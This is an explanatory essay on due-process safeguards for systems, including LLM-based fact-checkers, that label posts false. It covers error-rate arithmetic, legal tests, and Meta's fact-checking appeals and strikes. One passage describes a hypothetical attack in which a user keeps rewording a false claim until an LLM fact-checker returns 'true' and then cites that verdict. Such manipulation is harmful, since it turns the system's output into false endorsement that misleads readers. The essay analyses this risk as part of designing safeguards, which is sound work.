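# Procedural safeguards for AI systems that label claims as false

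## How software comes to label a claim false, and what due process asks of it

A misinformation label is a notice on a post or claim saying that it is false, misleading or in need of context. Facebook, TikTok and Twitter (now X) used such labels heavily during the COVID-19 pandemic, partly because labeling leaves the post in place and draws fewer complaints of censorship than removal. A label still harms the person who wrote the post, because it discourages readers from believing them and often brings penalties that readers never see.

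Professional fact-checkers cannot read everything, so organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States and Full Fact in Britain concentrate on claims that have spread widely or look likely to do damage, as Yajima, Oka and Okubo (2026) note in *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation*. Most posts never reach them. Software now does much of the remaining checking, and newer systems run on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT.

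People who object to a label tend to say both that it is wrong and that nobody gave them a fair hearing. More accurate software would help only with the first complaint. Lawyers have long dealt with the second under the name of due process, the fair steps a government must follow before it takes something from a person. Most proposals for fairer labels borrow from that tradition, and four safeguards recur in them: appeal, published criteria, independent review and audit logs.

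### From a post to a label

A labeling system is the software, people and rules that together decide which claims get a label. *Transparency as Architecture* (Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual automated sequence as claim detection, evidence retrieval, a verdict and a written justification. Platforms commonly add a matching step near the start and penalties at the end.

In claim detection, software picks out statements that somebody could check. "The earthquake killed forty people" is checkable, while "the government's response was a disgrace" is not. Jokes, sarcasm and quotations complicate this step, because a post can contain the words of a false claim without asserting it.

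The next step is claim matching, in which the software compares the statement with claims that already have a verdict and applies the same label if it finds a copy or near-copy. This lets a small number of human verdicts cover a very large number of posts, but a wrong verdict also spreads to every copy. A post that repeats a false claim in order to rebut it may get the label too.

When a claim has no earlier verdict, the software searches for evidence. In a method called retrieval-augmented generation, it fetches documents and gives them to a language model, which uses them to write its answer. The answer can be no better than the documents, and there may be few good ones during breaking news.

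The model then assigns a verdict, often with a confidence score, and somebody has to choose how high that score must be before a label goes up. A language model can give different answers to the same input, and Yajima and colleagues describe how a dishonest user could exploit this. A person who wants advertising revenue submits the claim that yesterday's earthquake was artificial, then keeps rewording it slightly and resubmitting it until the system returns "true". The person then posts the claim with the system's verdict as an endorsement. This attack is hypothetical, one of 32 risks that Yajima and colleagues identified by analysis, but it would require no unusual skill.

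Many systems also generate an explanation of the verdict. Schmitt and colleagues warn that these explanations can be after-the-fact accounts rather than the reasoning that led to the verdict. They also cite user studies in which explanations made verdicts seem clearer without reliably improving people's decisions, and sometimes left people overconfident. These findings matter because many systems rely on a journalist or moderator to catch the software's mistakes, and people under time pressure are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it.

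Finally, the platform labels the post. It may also rank the post lower so that fewer people see it, withdraw the account's advertising or fundraising tools, or record a strike, which is an entry in a running count that leads to heavier penalties. Children's Health Defense, a nonprofit that campaigns against vaccines, sued over such measures, and the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled on the case in *Children's Health Def. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024). The group complained of warning labels on its Facebook posts and, according to MLRC's *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Claimed Censorship Case Against Facebook* (2024), of restrictions on its ability to post and raise funds. Meta's *Brief in Opposition* (2025), filed when the group took the case to the US Supreme Court, attributes the limits on distribution, the removals and the unpublishing of the group's page primarily to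 decisions by independent fact-checkers.

European data suggest that visible labels can be a small part of how platforms moderate content. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires platforms to file a statement of reasons when they restrict content. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, examined about 153 million statements concerning synthetic media, from September 2023 to April 2026. Platforms reported about 130 million removals, 19 million demotions and only 1.4 million labels, and they had acted on their own initiative in 98% of cases. The figures are self-reported and cover synthetic media rather than false claims, so they are at best an indirect guide to misinformation labels.

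### Why accurate software can still be wrong most of the time

Suppose a system examines 1,000,000 posts, of which 2% are false. It labels 90% of the false posts as false, but also 5% of the true ones. It therefore labels 18,000 of the 20,000 false posts and 49,000 of the 980,000 true ones, so 73% of its 67,000 labels are wrong.

By the most obvious measure this is a good system. It handles 949,000 of the million posts correctly, which is an accuracy of about 95%. The trouble is that true posts outnumber false ones by forty-nine to one, so a small rate of mistakes on the true posts swamps a high rate of success on the false ones. If p is the share of posts that are false, c the share of false posts the system catches and f the share of true posts it wrongly flags, then the error rate, meaning the share of all labels that are wrong, is:

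(1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + pc]

The formula makes it easy to see which improvements help.

| Posts that are false | False posts caught | True posts flagged | Right labels | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 73% |
| 2% | 100% | 5% | 20,000 | 49,000 | 71% |
| 2% | 90% | 0.5% | 18,000 | 4,900 | 21% |
| 20% | 90% | 5% | 180,000 | 40,000 | 18% |

Catching every false post barely changes the error rate. Cutting false flags by a factor of ten lowers it a great deal, and so does examining only posts that are more likely to be false, such as those many users have reported. If 2% of posts are false, as in the original example, the system could wrongly flag only about one true post in 490 to bring the error rate down to 10%. These numbers are invented, and a real platform's could be better or worse, but the same arithmetic applies to any system that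 searches a large body of mostly true posts for a few false ones.

For *Learn the Facts About COVID-19* (2022), Ling, Gummadi and Zannettou collected about 41,000 TikTok videos in May 2021 by searching for 26 pandemic-related hashtags, then examined 222 English-language videos about COVID-19 by hand. They found that 37.3% carried a warning label despite containing no misinformation or harmful content. Sekwenz cited that figure in September 2026 as evidence that platforms apply labels inconsistently.

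The 37.3% is the share of all 222 videos, including those with no label, that TikTok labeled wrongly. It is not the share of labels that were wrong, which was about 81%. Ling and colleagues judged that 37 of the videos needed a label and that 17 of those had none, so 20 labels were correct and 83 were wrong. TikTok had labeled 83 of the 185 harmless videos, or 45%, nine times the rate in the invented example.

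The cause seems to have been a crude rule based on hashtags. About 99% of the videos with the hashtag #coronavirus had a label, whatever they contained, including one from the World Health Organization warning young people that they too could catch the virus. Of 143 videos that used a pandemic hashtag but were not about the pandemic, 33 also had a label.

There are good reasons to treat the 81% with caution. Ling and colleagues assumed that only harmful or misleading videos should have a label. But the labels read "Learn the facts about COVID-19" or "Learn more about COVID-19 vaccines", with no accusation of lying, and TikTok may have meant them as public information for anyone watching a video on the subject. The researchers' judgments were also uncertain. Two coders independently rated 50 of the videos and agreed less about whether a label was warranted than about anything else (a kappa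 score of 0.673, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and one coder alone rated the rest. The sample does not cover other languages, later years or systems built on language models. It does show how a platform can end up labeling mostly harmless posts when it uses an easily checked stand-in, such as a hashtag, for the question it wants to answer.

### What the four safeguards are meant to catch

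In an appeal, the person whose claim was labeled, or another affected person, asks somebody to review the decision. Appeals are meant to catch mistakes in individual cases, especially those caused by missing context, such as a joke labeled as if it were a serious claim. They do little about errors that nobody contests. Many people will not bother to appeal, and the author of a false post that escaped a label has no reason to.

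Published criteria are the rules or code that decide a label, made public so that anyone can read and test them. They are meant to catch bad rules and good rules applied unevenly. If TikTok had published a rule that every video with #coronavirus gets a notice, anyone could have predicted the World Health Organization case. However, people who know exactly what triggers a label can word their claims to avoid it, as the rewording trick shows.

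Independent review means a second decision by someone the original decision-maker does not control. It guards against reviewers with a stake in the answer and against organisations' ordinary reluctance to admit mistakes. Independence depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss the reviewers.

An audit log is a lasting record that outsiders can check, covering each decision, its inputs, the version of the rule and any later changes. It is meant to reveal what nobody noticed at the time, such as a threshold that changed the week before an election. For a system built on a language model, the log has to include the model version and the documents the system retrieved, because the model's explanation may not reflect how it reached the verdict. Each step also has to be recorded as it happens, because, as Schmitt and colleagues point out, once a journalist has edited a machine-written verdict,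 nobody can cleanly separate the journalist's work from the machine's.

These safeguards must protect against capture as well as honest error. Capture means control of a labeling system by an interest it ought to judge. The owner of a platform may want gentler treatment for friends or for the company's own business. A state may press the platform to label its critics, as Children's Health Defense alleged the US government did with Meta. A faction, such as a party or an organised group of users, may flood the system with complaints or ratings. The supplier of the model can shift thousands of verdicts through an update that the platform's staff never examine. Appeals rarely expose capture, because each decision may look defensible on its own. Detecting it usually takes a log that can be searched for patterns and a reviewer whom the captor cannot dismiss.

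### How much procedure is enough

Safeguards take time and money, so somebody has to decide how much protection a given decision deserves. The best-known answer in American law comes from the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, consulted his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that it thought his disability had ended. Eldridge replied in writing that it had not. The agency stopped the benefits anyway, and he sued, arguing that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the benefits stopped, not only afterwards.

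The Court set out three things to weigh:

- the private interest that the official action will affect
- the risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards
- the government's interest, including the expense and administrative burden of those safeguards

Eldridge lost because he could recover the missed payments if he won later, the decision to stop them depended mostly on medical evidence that a doctor could put in writing, and holding a hearing before every cut-off would be expensive. The justices still required, at a minimum, notice of the case against a person and a chance to answer it.

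The same weighing leads to different results for different labels. A generic notice with no penalty affects a small interest, so a short explanation and a simple appeal might be enough. A label that cuts a newspaper's reach in the week of an election affects a much larger one, and the comparison with Eldridge favours more procedure because restoring a post later does not bring back the readers who missed it. A system that gets 73% of its labels wrong would do badly on the risk of error under any reading of the test.

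*Mathews* also shows how appeal statistics can mislead. Groups supporting Eldridge pointed out that 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions were reversed. The Court replied that reversals came to 12.2% of all denials, and to 3.3% after excluding mistakes the agency had corrected at reconsideration. The 58.6% is an overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that are reversed, and it is a poor measure of the error rate because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Even the lower figures miss anyone wrongly cut off who never appealed. And because claimants could submit new evidence during the process, a reversal did not prove that the original decision was unreasonable. The overturn rates that platforms publish can be mistaken for error rates in the same way.

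### What changes when software decides

The *Mathews* test assumes that adding procedure costs money again in each new case. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron argued that this assumption fails for software. She was writing about government computer systems that cut off welfare benefits, put travellers on no-fly lists and removed voters from the rolls. To show that such a system had erred, a person might need an expert to examine its code, and a court weighing that expense against one person's benefits would probably refuse. But once an expert finds the flaw and a programmer fixes it, every later case gains at almost no extra cost, so a court that looks at a single case counts the whole expense but only a small part of the gain.

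In a hypothetical case where an expert inquiry costs $50,000 and a wrong label costs its target $200, the inquiry is not worth its cost for one person. But if the flaw it uncovers caused a tenth of the 49,000 wrong labels in the earlier example, the inquiry costs about $10 per wrong label.

Citron also found that programmers change rules when they turn them into code, usually without meaning to. Colorado's benefits system had held breast cancer patients to income and asset limits that federal and state law did not allow. Nobody had debated that rule, and the patients could not read it. The systems in Colorado and Texas made this worse by keeping no audit trail of the facts and rules behind each step. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) again traced the difficulty of challenging automated benefit decisions to missing audit trails.

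The remedies in Citron's article include compulsory audit trails, public source code, and tests that independent experts design and agencies run before launch and after every policy change. Citron also wanted officials who hear appeals to be trained about automation bias and to explain in detail why they relied on the computer. These proposals carry over to labels quite well, with one exception. The benefits systems ran on explicit rules, so publishing the code would have revealed the rule. Publishing a language model's code reveals very little about why it called a particular claim false, so outside testing matters more. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) had already proposed that regulators test automated systems that score people, and that individuals get a real chance to challenge the result.

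### Why fair procedure wins acceptance

Legitimacy, in the sense that matters for labels, is whether people have good reason to accept a decision they dislike. Perceived legitimacy is whether they do accept it. The two can differ, since many people may trust a captured system that has a polite appeals desk or hate an honest system. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) follows a tradition in sociology and uses "legitimacy" for what people believe. It stresses that the public can doubt a system's right to decide even when the system works well.

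The psychologist Tom Tyler has spent decades studying what produces that belief. He started from Thibaut and Walker's 1975 hypothesis that people's satisfaction with the outcome of a dispute depends on how fair they think the process was as well as on whether they won. Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?* found that seven things independently shaped whether citizens thought legal authorities had treated them fairly: the authorities' effort to be fair, their honesty, their ethical conduct, the chance to present one's side, the quality of the decision, the chance to have errors corrected, and the absence of bias. *Governing amid Diversity* brings together studies that found fair procedure also makes people more likely to accept a third party's decision voluntarily.

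Tyler found that what people meant by a fair procedure varied with the situation and not with the kind of person they were. If that holds online, people who cannot agree on whether a claim is true might still agree on how somebody should decide. That is far from certain, because Tyler studied legal authorities and not software. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?* is less encouraging for labels. It found that the strongest influence on public views of the courts was whether people saw judges as trustworthy and concerned about them, ahead of whether the courts let them speak or stayed neutral. The four safeguards mostly supply a voice and some assurance of neutrality. Concern is harder to convey through an automatic reply, and experiments on automated decisions have since tested how much that matters.

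### Why the Constitution does not settle the matter for platforms

In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court described due process under the American Constitution as a constraint on governmental decisions, and courts have applied the *Mathews* test to election offices that reject ballots. Meta and TikTok are private companies, so Children's Health Defense argued that Meta had acted for the government and that its labels therefore violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In a split decision, the Ninth Circuit held that it could not treat Meta as an arm of the state, according to Law360's *Split 9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Challenge To Meta's Vaccine Post Censorship* (2024).

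American law may even protect the labeler. In the 2024 case *Moody*, six Supreme Court justices recognised that selecting and presenting other people's speech is expression. AEI's *The Supreme Court's Recent Rulings Buttress Platforms' Wins* discusses this point alongside the vaccine cases. A law that told platforms how to decide on their labels would probably face a First Amendment challenge.

When a platform labels a person in the United States, that person generally has no constitutional right to notice, reasons or a hearing. Any safeguards come from a statute, the company's contracts or its own choice, and the company can drop those it chose. Europe has relied on statute. In *Content Moderation by AI Systems*, Fischman-Afori treats the Digital Services Act as an important step towards "digital due process" and calls on any platform that moderates content with AI to give reasons that people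 can understand, provide review by a human with real discretion, and give those affected a chance to be heard. But Fischman-Afori finds that the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act works more like product-safety law and does not deal directly with individual rights.

Abiri doubts that procedure alone can ever be enough for a private company. Reasons and appeals can make a platform's decisions less arbitrary, but they do not explain why that company should be judging public speech. Abiri thinks the rules need a public author, either through binding law or through arrangements in which companies and public bodies write them together. This is a strong objection, but public authorship would also involve the state more closely in labeling, and the state is one of the parties that might capture the process.

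## Meta's professional fact-checking programme: appeals to the body that made the decision

In December 2016 Facebook (now Meta) began working with outside fact-checking organisations, partly in response to false stories that had spread during that year's US presidential election. The fact-checkers decided whether a claim was false, and the company decided what to do about the post. This was meant to keep both the company and the government out of the verdicts. But a person who thought a verdict was wrong could usually appeal only to the organisation that had given it.

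### How a post gets a rating

The programme still runs outside the United States. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, updated in April 2025, software identifies likely misinformation from signals such as users' reports of "false information" and comments that express disbelief. Fact-checkers choose which of these posts to review from a dashboard, and can also review posts they find themselves. They may phone a source, consult public data or work out where a photograph came from.

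Meta may show a suspected post lower in people's feeds before anybody has reviewed it. The demotion then rests only on a prediction, so false alarms are likely. The best-known case is the *New York Post*'s October 2020 story about a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, whose father was then running for president. Facebook demoted the story while it waited for fact-checkers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, conceded in an August 2024 letter to Congress that this had been a mistake, and *Hear Me Out* (Davis, 2025) counts the episode among the programme's failures. Zuckerberg added that the company no longer did this in the United States. It may still do so elsewhere, and Meta does not explain on its page how long a demotion lasts if no fact-checker ever picks up the post.

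The fact-checkers include news agencies such as Agence France-Presse (AFP) and Germany's dpa, and specialist groups such as Full Fact and Germany's Correctiv. Meta requires each to hold a certificate from the International Fact-Checking Network or, in Europe, from the European Fact-Checking Standards Network. Meta also pays them, on terms that its *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for July to December 2025 describes only as "based on measurable outcomes". France and Spain have four partners each, while Hungary, Finland and Cyprus have only AFP.

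Fact-checkers in the programme generally leave alone opinion, obvious satire, claims that were true when written, and anything politicians say. Under Meta's *Content that fact-checkers prioritise*, fact-checkers themselves decide whether a post is opinion or a false claim presented as opinion. Meta defended the exemption for politicians by arguing that the public should be able to judge their words directly. Davis calls it an indefensible double standard, because ordinary users face checks that people with far more influence escape.

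### What each rating does

Meta defines the six current ratings, and the fact-checkers apply them. Facebook added "Altered" and "Missing context" in August 2020 to a list that consisted of "false", "partly false" and "false headline", according to the Philippine news site Rappler. The table combines the definitions in Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* with the consequences in its *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*.

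| Rating | What it covers | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| False | Claims with no basis in fact, such as a report of a natural disaster that never happened, or real footage passed off as showing another event | Label, drastic cut in reach, counts towards account penalties |
| Altered | Images, audio or video edited or generated in a misleading way, such as cutting "not" out of "I will not do X" | Label, drastic cut in reach, counts towards account penalties |
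| Partly false | Some factual errors, or a mix of true and false claims, such as a miscalculated cost for a government programme | Label, smaller cut in reach |
| Missing context | Content that implies something false without stating it, such as selective use of a study's data | Label, usually no cut in reach |
| Satire | Irony or exaggeration that a reasonable user might not recognise at once | No label, but a link to the fact-checker's article on Facebook |
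| True | Nothing inaccurate or misleading | No label, but a link to the fact-checker's article on Facebook |

Meta also keeps posts with any of the first four ratings out of advertisements and recommendations.

Meta's published rating criteria are reasonably good. Someone whose post is rated False can read the definition and argue that the post does not meet it. A "Missing context" rating is harder to contest because it depends on what the fact-checker thinks the post implies.

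After a fact-checker rates a post, matching software looks for copies. Meta labels posts that are the same or almost exactly the same, but generally not posts that make a similar claim in other words, because a small change of wording can make a false claim true. Even this cautious form of claim matching has a very wide reach. Instagram's *Reducing the distribution of false information* describes image matching that finds copies on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and a label that everyone in the world sees. Caution about wording would not necessarily prevent a mistake when an identical picture carries a new caption that makes a different point.

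Accounts that repeatedly share False or Altered content face restrictions for 90 days. Meta ranks all their posts lower, including the accurate ones. Pages, groups and websites lose the ability to advertise and earn money, and Meta may warn people who try to follow them. Meta keeps count through strikes, but its page on penalties does not give the number that counts as "repeatedly", so account owners cannot tell from the published rules how close they are to the next penalty.

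Meta labels far more content than journalists could by hand. It reports twice a year under the EU's voluntary Code of Conduct on Disinformation. Between July and December 2025, it labeled over 17 million pieces of content on Facebook in Europe and over 280,000 on Instagram. The Facebook labels drew on about 120,000 articles by fact-checkers, or roughly 140 labels per article. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) puts the EU total for all of 2025 at 49.34 million and attributes the scale to matching.

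Meta also reports that users abandoned 57.8% of attempts to reshare labeled Facebook posts in France, 49.5% in Germany and 28.7% in Romania. These figures do not measure the label's effect, because some people would have abandoned the attempt anyway and there is no comparison with unlabeled posts. But they suggest that being labeled matters to anyone who depends on their posts being shared.

### One request, to the organisation that gave the rating

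Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) explained that publishers should take disputes to the fact-checkers. An Instagram help page, as it stood in May 2024, describes the later procedure. A user can correct the post and ask for the label to be removed, or can argue that the rating was wrong and link to a source. Users can make only one request per rating and should do so within seven days. Fact-checkers try to answer within three business days, but Meta automatically rejects any request that nobody has processed after 14. If several organisations rated the post, all of them must change their ratings before the penalties end.

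Full Fact's *How we suggest people on Facebook and Instagram correct posts* warns against deleting the post, because the strike stays on the account and the fact-checker can no longer process a correction.

Myth Detector, a partner in Georgia, says openly that it decides disputes over its own ratings. It considers the user's arguments and then revokes or upholds the rating. One advantage is that the fact-checker already knows the evidence and can fix a plain mistake in minutes. The arrangement also works well for users who accept the rating, who may be the majority. StopFake, a partner in Ukraine, notes in its *Policy for Corrections* (2024) that people usually contact it after they have already corrected the post.

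An appeal is a much weaker safeguard for users who think the fact-checker is wrong, because they are asking an organisation to admit a public mistake. The 14-day rule weakens it further, since the rating stands if the fact-checker does nothing. Instagram wrote on its page that Meta might handle some reviews, but did not specify which ones, and Meta wrote in its rating guidelines of the same month that it does not change ratings.

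The EU report is the closest thing to a public record of appeals. It counts posts that Meta demoted for "likely misinformation", a category that may include posts software demoted before any fact-checker saw them and that excludes posts that were labelled but not demoted. Meta rounds most of the numbers down, so the percentages are approximate.

| July–December 2025, Europe | Facebook | Instagram |
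|---|---|---|
| Demoted | over 7.2 million | over 38,000 |
| Appealed | over 120,000 (1.7%) | over 2,900 (7.6%) |
| Restored after appeal | 11,823 | 275 |
| Restored, as a share of appeals | about 10% | about 9% |
| Restored, as a share of demotions | 0.16% | 0.7% |

The last row leaves out wrong demotions that nobody contested, and fewer than 2% of Facebook demotions led to an appeal. A 5% error rate would mean 360,000 wrong demotions, three times the total number of appeals. The 10% overturn rate also presumably includes some posts that were restored because their authors had corrected them.

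According to the report, Meta or its partners took a median of around 130 hours, or five and a half days, to deal with a Facebook appeal in most countries, but 28 days in Germany, 56 in Spain and 65 in Italy. Those three countries produced nearly half of all Facebook appeals. A median of 65 days seems inconsistent with automatic rejection after 14, unless the rule on Facebook differs or has changed since 2024. Even five days is slow because, as Mündges points out, most of a viral post's views come in its first hours. A successful appeal therefore mainly clears the account's record.

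### Who checks the fact-checkers

Since the appeal goes back to the fact-checker, most of the programme's independent review has to come from the International Fact-Checking Network, which certifies fact-checkers. The network belongs to the Poynter Institute, a journalism school in Florida. Its code of principles, first published in 2016, commits members to nonpartisanship and fairness, and to openness about their sources, funding and organisation, methods, and corrections. Outside assessors, often journalism academics, examine each organisation's work against the code every year, and the network's advisory board decides whether to certify it. Anyone can complain to the network that a member has broken the code.

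The network can revoke a fact-checker's certificate, and with it the fact-checker's place in Meta's programme, but it judges organisations rather than individual ratings. It also has ties to the fact-checkers it supervises and to Meta. Working fact-checkers sit on its board, Poynter owns PolitiFact, which was one of Meta's American partners, and WhatsApp, a Meta company, gave the network $1 million in 2020.

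In 2019 Live Action, an American anti-abortion group, disputed a fact-check of its videos, which claimed that abortion is never medically necessary. Health Feedback, a site on which scientists review health claims, had rated this false, and Facebook had cut the videos' reach. Live Action objected that two of the doctors Health Feedback consulted were abortion providers with positions in groups that campaign for abortion rights. In September four Republican senators wrote to Zuckerberg, and Facebook withdrew the label while the International Fact-Checking Network investigated.

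The network concluded that Health Feedback had fallen short of the code by not telling readers about the doctors' positions, but it did not overturn the rating. Science Feedback, the French nonprofit that runs Health Feedback, defended the rating on the medical evidence, which includes conditions in which continuing a pregnancy can kill the patient. That defence seems right, because the claim was false whoever reviewed it, and a doctor who treats such patients is an obvious person to ask. But readers who distrusted the verdict could fairly complain that nobody had told them about an interest they would have cared about, and a check on accuracy alone would not have found the omission.

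The code deals mainly with disclosure, so it did not settle whether doctors with those positions should have reviewed the claim. The label was removed, pending the investigation, only after four senators had intervened, and most people with a complaint about a label do not have that kind of support.

### The BMJ's complaint about Lead Stories

In November 2021 the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, published a whistleblower's allegations of poor practice at three sites where the contractor Ventavia had run part of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. Readers soon reported that they could not share the article on Facebook, or that Facebook had warned them about the penalties for repeatedly sharing false information. Lead Stories, one of Meta's ten American fact-checking partners at the time, had rated the article "Missing Context".

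The *BMJ* contacted Lead Stories, which stood by the label, and then wrote an open letter to Zuckerberg. Facebook did not answer the letter, but Lead Stories responded with a series of articles on its website and posts on Twitter that criticised both the journal and the reporter.

Lead Stories gave three reasons in its reply. It thought the headline and parts of the text overstated the damage to the trial's data. It doubted the whistleblower, who had not always supported COVID vaccines on social media. It had also considered that opponents of vaccines were sharing the article widely. "Missing Context" is meant for objections like the first, and reasonable people could disagree about it. The other two are much weaker. A person's opinions about vaccines do not show whether a clinic kept proper records, and Meta now defines the rating by what content implies, not by who shares it.

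The *BMJ* received a notice, reasons and an answer, but only people who had already made up their minds considered its appeal. Facebook's policy was that such appeals took place independently of Facebook, so the company was responsible for the penalty but unavailable to discuss it. Under a temporary pandemic rule, Facebook reduced the reach even of "Missing Context" posts when they concerned COVID-19. EFF argued that a company may hand fact-checking to outsiders but must run its own appeals, and pointed out that Facebook had endorsed the Santa Clara Principles, a set of content moderation standards that call for an accessible appeals process. If a journal with the *BMJ*'s standing could not get a second opinion, a small publisher probably could not either.

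### Stossel v. Meta

Davis recounts that John Stossel, an American television journalist, sued over two videos that Climate Feedback, another Science Feedback site, had reviewed. In the first, Stossel argued that climate change had contributed to the California wildfires of 2020 but that poor forest management mattered more. Facebook labeled it "Missing Context" and linked to a page that rated as misleading the claim that forest fires are caused by poor management and "not by climate change". Stossel had not made that claim. In the second, he questioned what he saw as climate alarmism, and Facebook labeled it "Partly False". Stossel complained that the review identified no false fact in the video but attacked its reasoning.

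Stossel alleged defamation, which in American law requires a false statement of fact. Meta and Science Feedback answered that the labels expressed opinions, which the First Amendment protects. The federal district court in California agreed and dismissed the case in 2022 under the state's anti-SLAPP law, which lets defendants have weak lawsuits over speech dismissed early. The court reasoned that calling a process a fact-check does not turn its result into a statement of objective fact.

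Davis goes a bit too far in concluding that what Facebook presented as fact-checking was really subjective evaluation. The court had to decide whether the labels could support a defamation claim, and a judge can call "missing context" an opinion without thinking it is a bad one. Many ratings, such as those for fake quotes, are plainly factual. But the ruling does leave people in Stossel's position badly off. He complained that the fact-checker had rebutted something the wildfire video did not claim. Any independent reviewer could have settled this by watching the video, but the court never had to decide it. Americans could expect little help from judges, and the only other appeal was to Climate Feedback.

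### Strikes that Facebook's own staff removed

All three disputes were public, since anyone can see a label and dispute a fact-checker's article. Outsiders cannot see Meta's strikes, and in 2020 it emerged that some had disappeared.

That August, NBC News reported, based on leaked internal discussions covering about six months, that Facebook employees had deleted strikes against conservative pages after managers or partner staff raised the cases internally. The pages that escaped penalties included those of Breitbart, PragerU and the commentators Diamond and Silk. The employees were worried about being accused of bias against conservatives. BuzzFeed News reported around the same time that Facebook had fired an engineer who had gathered evidence of such treatment. Facebook said the engineer had broken its rules on respectful communication.

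Facebook did not deny that it removed strikes. It answered that it deferred to fact-checkers on ratings but was itself responsible for penalties, and could decide that a particular rating did not warrant further consequences. Such discretion can be sensible when it follows a public rule that any account can benefit from. Meta now says, for example, that it may apply a single penalty when an account posts much the same thing several times in a short period. But helping a page because its owner has a contact at the company, or because punishing it would be awkward, is a clear case of capture by the owner.

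None of the programme's safeguards would have revealed that Facebook staff were removing strikes from pages. The ratings stayed up, so the fact-checkers had no reason to suspect anything, and the pages that benefited were not going to appeal. The fact-checking network supervises fact-checkers and has no power over Facebook. The evidence existed only because Facebook's internal systems recorded what staff had done, and it became public only because somebody leaked it. A public log of strikes, with the reason for each removal, would have shown the same pattern without anybody risking their job.

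### The end of the programme in the United States

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, in which users write the corrections. Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers were too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they had created. The company added that experts have biases like everyone else, and that a programme meant to inform people had too often become a way to censor them. The news agency AFP, one of the programme's partners, noted in Sarawak Tribune's *How Meta’s fact-checking programme works* that the change fitted the priorities of the incoming president, Donald Trump.

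The fact-checkers' main reply was that they had never been able to censor anybody. The Journal (2025), the Irish partner, wrote that fact-checkers could neither block nor remove content and that the programme existed to provide context. *From moderation to chaos* (Cazzamatta) supports this, drawing on 2,053 debunking articles from 16 partners in eight European and Latin American countries and interviews with 30 experts. It found that the fact-checkers had no power to take posts down. Flagged content was removed in only about 30% of cases, and the rest stayed online, often without a label.

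Fact-checkers did not delete posts, which answers the charge of deletion but not the whole complaint. A False rating drastically cut a post's reach, and enough of them cost a publisher its income. The fact-checkers knew their ratings triggered these penalties, but Meta chose them and could have dropped them while keeping the labels. Meta's announcement included no figures on bias. A searchable record of every rating, dispute and outcome might have let outsiders test that accusation, but the company had not produced one in eight years.

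Meta stopped adding strikes to American accounts that share fact-checked content and, apart from certain hoaxes, stopped demoting such content for people in the United States. The programme has continued abroad, as Franco Piccato, who runs the Argentine fact-checker Chequeado, confirmed in CIVICUS's *Fact-checking is not censorship, but a tool to provide context and evidence* (2026). According to Mündges, however, a false story from an American page can spread abroad without correction, because Meta discourages fact-checkers from labeling posts by publishers outside their own country and American notes do not appear to users elsewhere.

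In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Nobody can see the notes during the test, and fact-checking continues. LatamChequea (2026), a network of 47 fact-checking organisations, reports that Meta may gradually replace the programme there, in which 14 organisations take part. The network wants Meta to run notes and fact-checking side by side, partly because note writers rely on fact-checkers' articles as sources, a dependence that Meta's Oversight Board has also stressed. Mündges found nothing in the announcement about what result would persuade Meta to keep professional fact-checking in any of the 16 countries. Meta tells the EU that its commitments to fact-checkers remain under review.

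## Review from outside the company: Meta's Oversight Board and Europe's dispute bodies

A person who distrusts Meta's fact-checkers gains little by appealing to them, but two kinds of outside organisation now offer a second opinion. Meta created the Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions about posts on its platforms. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives users the right to take complaints against platforms to out-of-court dispute settlement bodies, which are private organisations certified by national regulators. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, is an Irish company that took its first cases in November 2024 and publishes detailed figures on its work.

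Meta's Oversight Board and Europe's dispute bodies mostly review posts that a platform has removed or refused to remove, and they see few labels. But labels depend on much of the same technology and process, including the matching software, and the Board and the dispute bodies differ in ways that matter for anyone designing a review of labels.

| | Oversight Board | Appeals Centre Europe |
|---|---|---|
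| Who pays | Meta, through a trust | Platforms, through a fee for each case |
| Who appoints | Meta chose the founding co-chairs and picked the other founding members with them; the Board now proposes new members and the trustees appoint them | The centre chooses its own reviewers, and the Irish regulator certifies the centre |
| Which cases arrive | A few that the Board selects from users' appeals, and policy questions from Meta | Any dispute within its scope that an EU user files |
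| Do rulings bind | Yes for the post, no for wider recommendations | No |
| What the reviewer sees | Whatever Meta supplies in answer to the Board's questions | The disputed post, if the platform sends it |

### Who pays the reviewer

The trust makes it harder for Meta to punish the Board for an unwelcome ruling, though in the long run the Board still needs money from the company it judges. Appeals Centre Europe also has a link to Meta, because it started with a grant from the same trust, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act*. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ (2025) reported that fees charged to platforms for each case would fund the Centre from then on.

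Under the Act's text, as published by the Council of the EU, the platform pays all of those fees when the user wins. When the platform wins, the user does not have to repay its costs unless the user plainly acted in bad faith. Users pay nothing or a nominal sum, and a body may not charge platforms more than its own costs.

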